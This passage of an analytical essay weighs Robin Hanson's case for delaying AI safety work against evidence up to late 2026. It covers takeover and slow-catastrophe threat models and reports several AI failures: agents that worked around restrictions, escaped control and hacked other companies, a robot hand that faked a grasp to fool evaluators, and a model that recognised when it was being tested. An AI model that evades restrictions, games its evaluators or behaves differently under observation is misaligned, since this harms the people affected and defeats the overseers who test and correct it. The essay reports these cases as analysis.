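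Performance also improves by much less than the savings in computing power might suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the avoidable part of a transformer's prediction error shrinks roughly as *C*^−0.093, where *C* is computing power. A hundredfold saving therefore lowers that error by only about 35% if the developer spends the same as before. Nobody knows how much practical ability such a reduction adds, let alone how much power over rivals.

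The transformer didn't let one project pull away, because Google published the design and its competitors built on it. A small team would have struggled to exploit it anyway. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea may look modest in small experiments, and that developers with the most computing power gain the most from it. This makes an initially small project a less likely source of foom. It offers less reassurance about large developers, especially if they keep their next such discovery secret.

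More recent progress looks closer to what Hanson expected. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. This fits Hanson's 2008 argument that AI systems improve mainly by gathering content, which includes data. But the comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the largest change in architecture, the earlier switch to transformers. Patel and Han also used small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen data, and they think work on models was valuable mainly because it let developers use far more computing power.

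### Faster progress and the gap between companies

AI now helps to build its successors, so people can try to measure the feedback that Hanson discussed in the abstract. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

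Google's accounts are harder to reconcile. In October 2026, Google stated in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was automating some parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. That is much weaker than the self-rewriting AI Yudkowsky described in 2008, and it could contribute to progress without speeding up research much overall.

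The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before further training turns it into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

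This need not mean that OpenAI's AI is improving itself seven times as fast. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, which fits this explanation. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

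These figures measure how fast companies are progressing, but foom also requires one company to leave the others behind. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, offers a partial test. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining computing power. Reasoning was therefore a fairly large single advance, and one company had it first.

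That company was OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observed that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, which carried it past its competitors. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, after which the company took the lead. The blogger suspects that METR was measuring this delayed arrival of reasoning methods rather than a new effect of AI on research. Whatever the cause, a rival matched OpenAI's speed after about a year, as one would expect if Hanson is right that ideas leak and are rediscovered.

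To outgrow the rest of the world, a small project would need a growth advantage that is very large or lasts for years. If a project starts with 0.1% of the world's AI capability, measured on some common scale, and doubles its capability twice a year while everyone else's doubles once, it needs about ten years to outgrow the rest of the world combined. To do so in six months, it would need about 20 more doublings a year than everyone else. A developer that starts with 10% needs just over three years at the original growth rates. Self-improvement could make the advantage grow over time, but nobody has yet observed a lead that behaves this way.

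The evidence therefore supports Hanson's doubts about a small project more strongly than his doubts about a large one. In 2014 he assumed that feedback would work nearly as well outside a project as inside it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the largest developers now use internal models stronger than any they sell, and run them with far more computing power than their customers have. Several companies are in this position, which limits the advantage of any one of them. But a company that already has a large share needs a much smaller advantage to dominate, so Hanson's figure of less than 1% is hard to defend for that case.

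The remaining protection Hanson relies on is that people would notice an AI's growth. He has complained that critics explain why its owners missed the early growth by citing the AI's superior intelligence, which it would gain only by growing. The critics answer that an AI would not need superior intelligence to go unnoticed, because companies often do not know what a model can do during training or for some time afterwards.

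Outsiders know even less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed such shared measures, but warned that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at science and programming. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare across companies because each company divides up text differently and trains on different data. The curves can show that one company has sped up, but not how far ahead of the others it is.

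## Other reasons to start early, and whether it is still early

By 2019 many people were telling Hanson that they worried less about foom but had new fears just as serious. He found it hard to see which of these fears could justify a big effort before anyone knew much about powerful AI. He responded at most length to the fear raised by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

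In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described many AI systems spreading through the economy while people gradually lose their influence over it, rather than a single AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone.

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as winning a vote or lowering the number of reported crimes, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping a voter choose wisely or actually preventing crime. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to widen this gap. A police force might end up with systems that hide its failures and suppress complaints, because people then report feeling safer.

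At first, people would correct such failures by choosing better measures and banning the worst manipulation. Later the systems would become too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people would give that job to other AI systems, which would also pursue measurable goals. Eventually, millions of systems at once would resist large reforms. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

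Christiano also feared that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because good results would help it gain influence, and a convincing pretence of good behaviour would pass any test for it. The system would make itself useful until humans could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He was somewhat reassured that developers modify successful systems gradually, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to pretend.

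This scenario gives a reason to hurry, since repairs become harder as people come to depend on systems they do not understand. Christiano also warned that if people deal promptly with small failures, they may never see the medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more. But these are reasons to act before people hand over control, which could happen long after capable systems appear. They do not show that anyone could have done useful work decades before such systems existed.

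### What economists know about agents

In economics, an agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal. The principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent may earn more than the job requires. Economists call this surplus an agency rent.

Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that smarter agents would collect such large rents that people would end up disastrously worse off. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he replied that he knew of nothing in the large body of research on agency that supports this. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable helpers. In an earlier post there, he had argued that agency costs are mostly waste and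 comfortable jobs, not wealth that someone else accumulates.

A textbook model, which neither man used, helps to show where they differ. Suppose that honest work costs the agent *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, while an agent who shirks still appears to succeed with probability *q*. The principal sees only apparent success and cannot fine the agent for failing. To make honest work worthwhile, the principal has to pay a bonus of at least *c*/(*p* − *q*) for each success, which gives the agent a rent of

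*qc*/(*p* − *q*).

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, the rent is 1.25 times the cost of the work. As Hanson would expect, the formula does not include intelligence. But an agent clever enough to fake success raises *q*, and if *q* reaches 0.8, the rent is eight times the cost of the work. Even then, a principal who understands the situation can refuse to hire anyone, so the model cannot represent an agent who leaves the principal worse off than before. One of Hanson's commenters made this objection to the standard theory as a whole.

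In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) objected that agents have historically often betrayed their rulers, sometimes with disastrous results. He thought economists were assuming institutions strong enough to detect and deter such behaviour. Hanson answered that a few betrayals do not show that smarter agents are worse on average.

Christiano replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that he had not predicted enormous rents. He expected AI systems to grow rich and then compete with humans for control of the future. In his version of Hanson's example, the young ruler suffers when a neighbouring kingdom acquires much smarter advisers, because keeping up means deferring more and more to advisers at home. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, 2020) quotes his later comparison with the rise of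 China, which may make Americans richer in absolute terms but reduces their share of influence and creates the possibility of conflict.

Hanson told AI Impacts that this answer baffled him, because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of the essay. His reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written about investors whose advisers manipulate them. But Hanson gave the economic research too much weight. Carlier and Davidson searched widely, asked several specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. They also thought competition between AI agents might keep rents low, because the agents are easy to copy.

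Hanson ended his post by arguing that even unusually severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them so far ahead. Christiano's clarification explains why the outcome could be bad for people who care about humanity's share of the future, but it does not answer that argument. Hanson seems to care less about humanity's share. He has compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to, who mostly need its inhabitants to respect their property.

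A comfortable retirement requires the AI systems to keep obeying the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects them not to, argued with Hanson about this in the comments under *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). Kokotajlo imagined an island called Atlantis that admits European workers in 1500 but forbids its own people to learn European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run nearly everything. He thought the islanders should have been afraid long before then, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans began as servants. He expected AI systems to combine against humans in the same way, as humans once did against horses. A commenter who appears to be Hanson accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form such a coalition, pointing out that horses did not build humans or put each one to work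 for a particular horse.

### Value drift

Some people fear that AI systems will develop values that people today would hate. Hanson told AI Impacts that every generation has faced this problem with its children. Nobody has found a limit on how far human values can change, so he models them as a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps that can end up anywhere. The first AI systems will suit the people who make them. Their values may drift later, but human values may drift just as far, especially once people can alter minds directly.

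In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* Hanson compared this fear with older worries about immigration, rebellious youth and genetic engineering. He advised people who have it to try to slow change in general rather than focus on AI.

Hanson granted that AI might speed up the drift in values, but this matters more than he allowed. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If AI caused values to take 100 steps in the time they now take one, they would typically drift ten times as far in a century. AI would then deserve more attention than most other causes of change, even if it is not different in kind.

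Early work would help against drift if the values of the first powerful systems tended to last, or if those systems could hold later values steady. Nobody has shown either, and in both cases the time to act would be when people build those systems. Hanson does take drift seriously as a human problem. In The Trajectory's undated interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that kept earlier civilisations going.

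### What became of the early research

Hanson appears to have written another comment in the 2022 discussion with Kokotajlo, arguing that any of these fears justifies early work only if there is something useful to do now, even if AI might arrive within a few decades. Enough time has passed to check this against two early lines of research.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. A system tried out behaviour in an Atari game or a simulated robot body, and a person watched two short clips and chose the better one. From many such choices, a neural network learned to give each clip a score *r*, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

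1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

A lead of one point therefore means people prefer A about 73% of the time. The system then practised whatever raised its score. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, moved from games to chatbots within five years. In 2022 OpenAI researchers applied it to the language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

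This research partly fits Hanson's rule, because the researchers had working systems and could watch them fail. One simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. That is a small version of the problem Christiano described two years later. But the research fits badly with Hanson's timing. In 2017 he was telling readers that advanced AI was centuries away. In the comments on his 2019 post, he wrote that he had sampled the work on AI safety and seen nothing worth doing then rather than later.

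Hanson could answer that companies wanted usable chatbots and would soon have invented something similar. That is plausible, and it would mean that starting early gained only a few years. The method also rewards whatever people approve of, so it doesn't solve Christiano's measurement problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, worked on more abstract questions. Its *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Any reasoner with limited time needs to do something like this, but developers do not use the result to control chatbots. In a January 2024 strategy update, the institute said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It thought that research on making advanced AI safe was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

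The institute's explanation is a shortage of time, which is a reason to wish more people had started sooner. Hanson would say its researchers had no concrete systems to study. Both could be true. Two cases picked with hindsight cannot show how early research usually turns out, but the more successful one started from systems that people could run.

### Hanson's forecasts

Bergal (2019), who had interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, thought Hanson's long AI timelines explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk. In 2017 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that AI, meaning software that does almost all jobs, was several centuries away unless ems (brain emulations) came first. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, while AI researchers typically said about 50 years.

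Hanson told AI Impacts why he distrusted the researchers' figure. Survey respondents gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs as when asked when computers could do almost everything. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years. A field that has covered a tenth of the distance in that time needs another 180 years at the same pace. He accepted that the method fails if conditions change.

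AI capabilities are now improving rapidly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend continued for 22 months, the horizon would be about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. These are mostly software tasks with answers that METR can check, and many jobs are less tidy. Even so, this record makes it hard to still expect a wait of a century.

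Expert opinion has moved too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes many experts who were sceptical of short forecasts in 2025 but began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, Christiano warned on a podcast in November of that year that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. Such swings are a reason to be cautious about anyone's forecasts, and Hanson has seen several waves of excitement about AI come and go.

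Hanson puts more trust in measures of AI's economic effects, which have moved more slowly. In his study of American jobs, pay and employment hardly changed when a job became more or less automated. In 2022 he estimated that AI made up less than 5% of the economy. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and Gallup found in November that 16% of US employees use it at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. There are also signs of larger effects. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause.

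In *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), the economist Charles Jones (2026) explains how AI can improve quickly while the economy grows slowly. Many tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only humans can do hold back the rest. For instance, if machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person does the remainder at the old speed, the whole job goes at most ten times as fast. Jones thinks this will delay the effects of AI but not prevent them.

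One example comes from economics, Hanson's own profession. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. The ten people are still necessary, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted negatively.

The share of the economy is the wrong measure for deciding when to start, though. Hanson's reason for waiting was that people had no concrete systems to examine, and a system can be worth examining long before it does most jobs. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was already a fine time to work on "actual, concrete problems". His rule for building a research field also supports starting early. If a field takes 20 years to build and AI can do most jobs by 2035, work should have begun in 2015, two years before he published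 his argument for waiting.

Hanson may have changed his mind about dates. In March 2023, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected the economy to enter a period of much faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries". His latest readily available dated statement on timing is his April 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, where he wrote that AI systems were not yet powerful enough to cause harm and that people knew hardly anything about the structure of later, more dangerous ones. In an undated interview with Info-Tech, he still saw a substantial chance that ems would be the first human-level AI. These statements don't show what he thinks of the systems of late 2026.

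### Failures that people can study now

In 2022 Hanson observed that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Systems have since behaved badly enough to give researchers plenty to study. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes how its Claude models acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

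Hanson would expect this pattern. The failures were small and came before any catastrophe, and the owner responded to them. But some affected outsiders, and the owner did not always respond quickly. In July one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A more serious case at OpenAI also came to light slowly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August the public learned that the events were much worse than the company had first implied. These writers expect catastrophe and chose their examples accordingly, but the delay matters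 for Hanson's argument because waiting for problems to appear works only if the people who see them first tell everyone else.

When researchers can measure a failure, they can sometimes fix it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence for Hanson's belief that work becomes more productive once the problem is concrete. It also gives a new reason to save some money for later, when AI systems may do such research more cheaply. But the agents had clear scores to improve, and Christiano worries about goals that nobody can score. AI systems are also worse than humans at judging which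 research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, the best model agreed with experts on which of two safety proposals was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Learning from observation also becomes harder if a system can detect that it is being watched. The UK AI Security Institute ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers want, on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. A model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests, and good results would then reveal little about how it behaves outside them. The finding does not prove that this model would behave differently outside tests.

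Hanson answers in his 2023 essay that humans also deceive when they can get away with it. Employers and governments therefore test people in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change. That works when the tester can invent a situation the subject does not recognise, and the institute's result suggests that this is becoming difficult. Researchers can work on better tests now, with the systems they already have.
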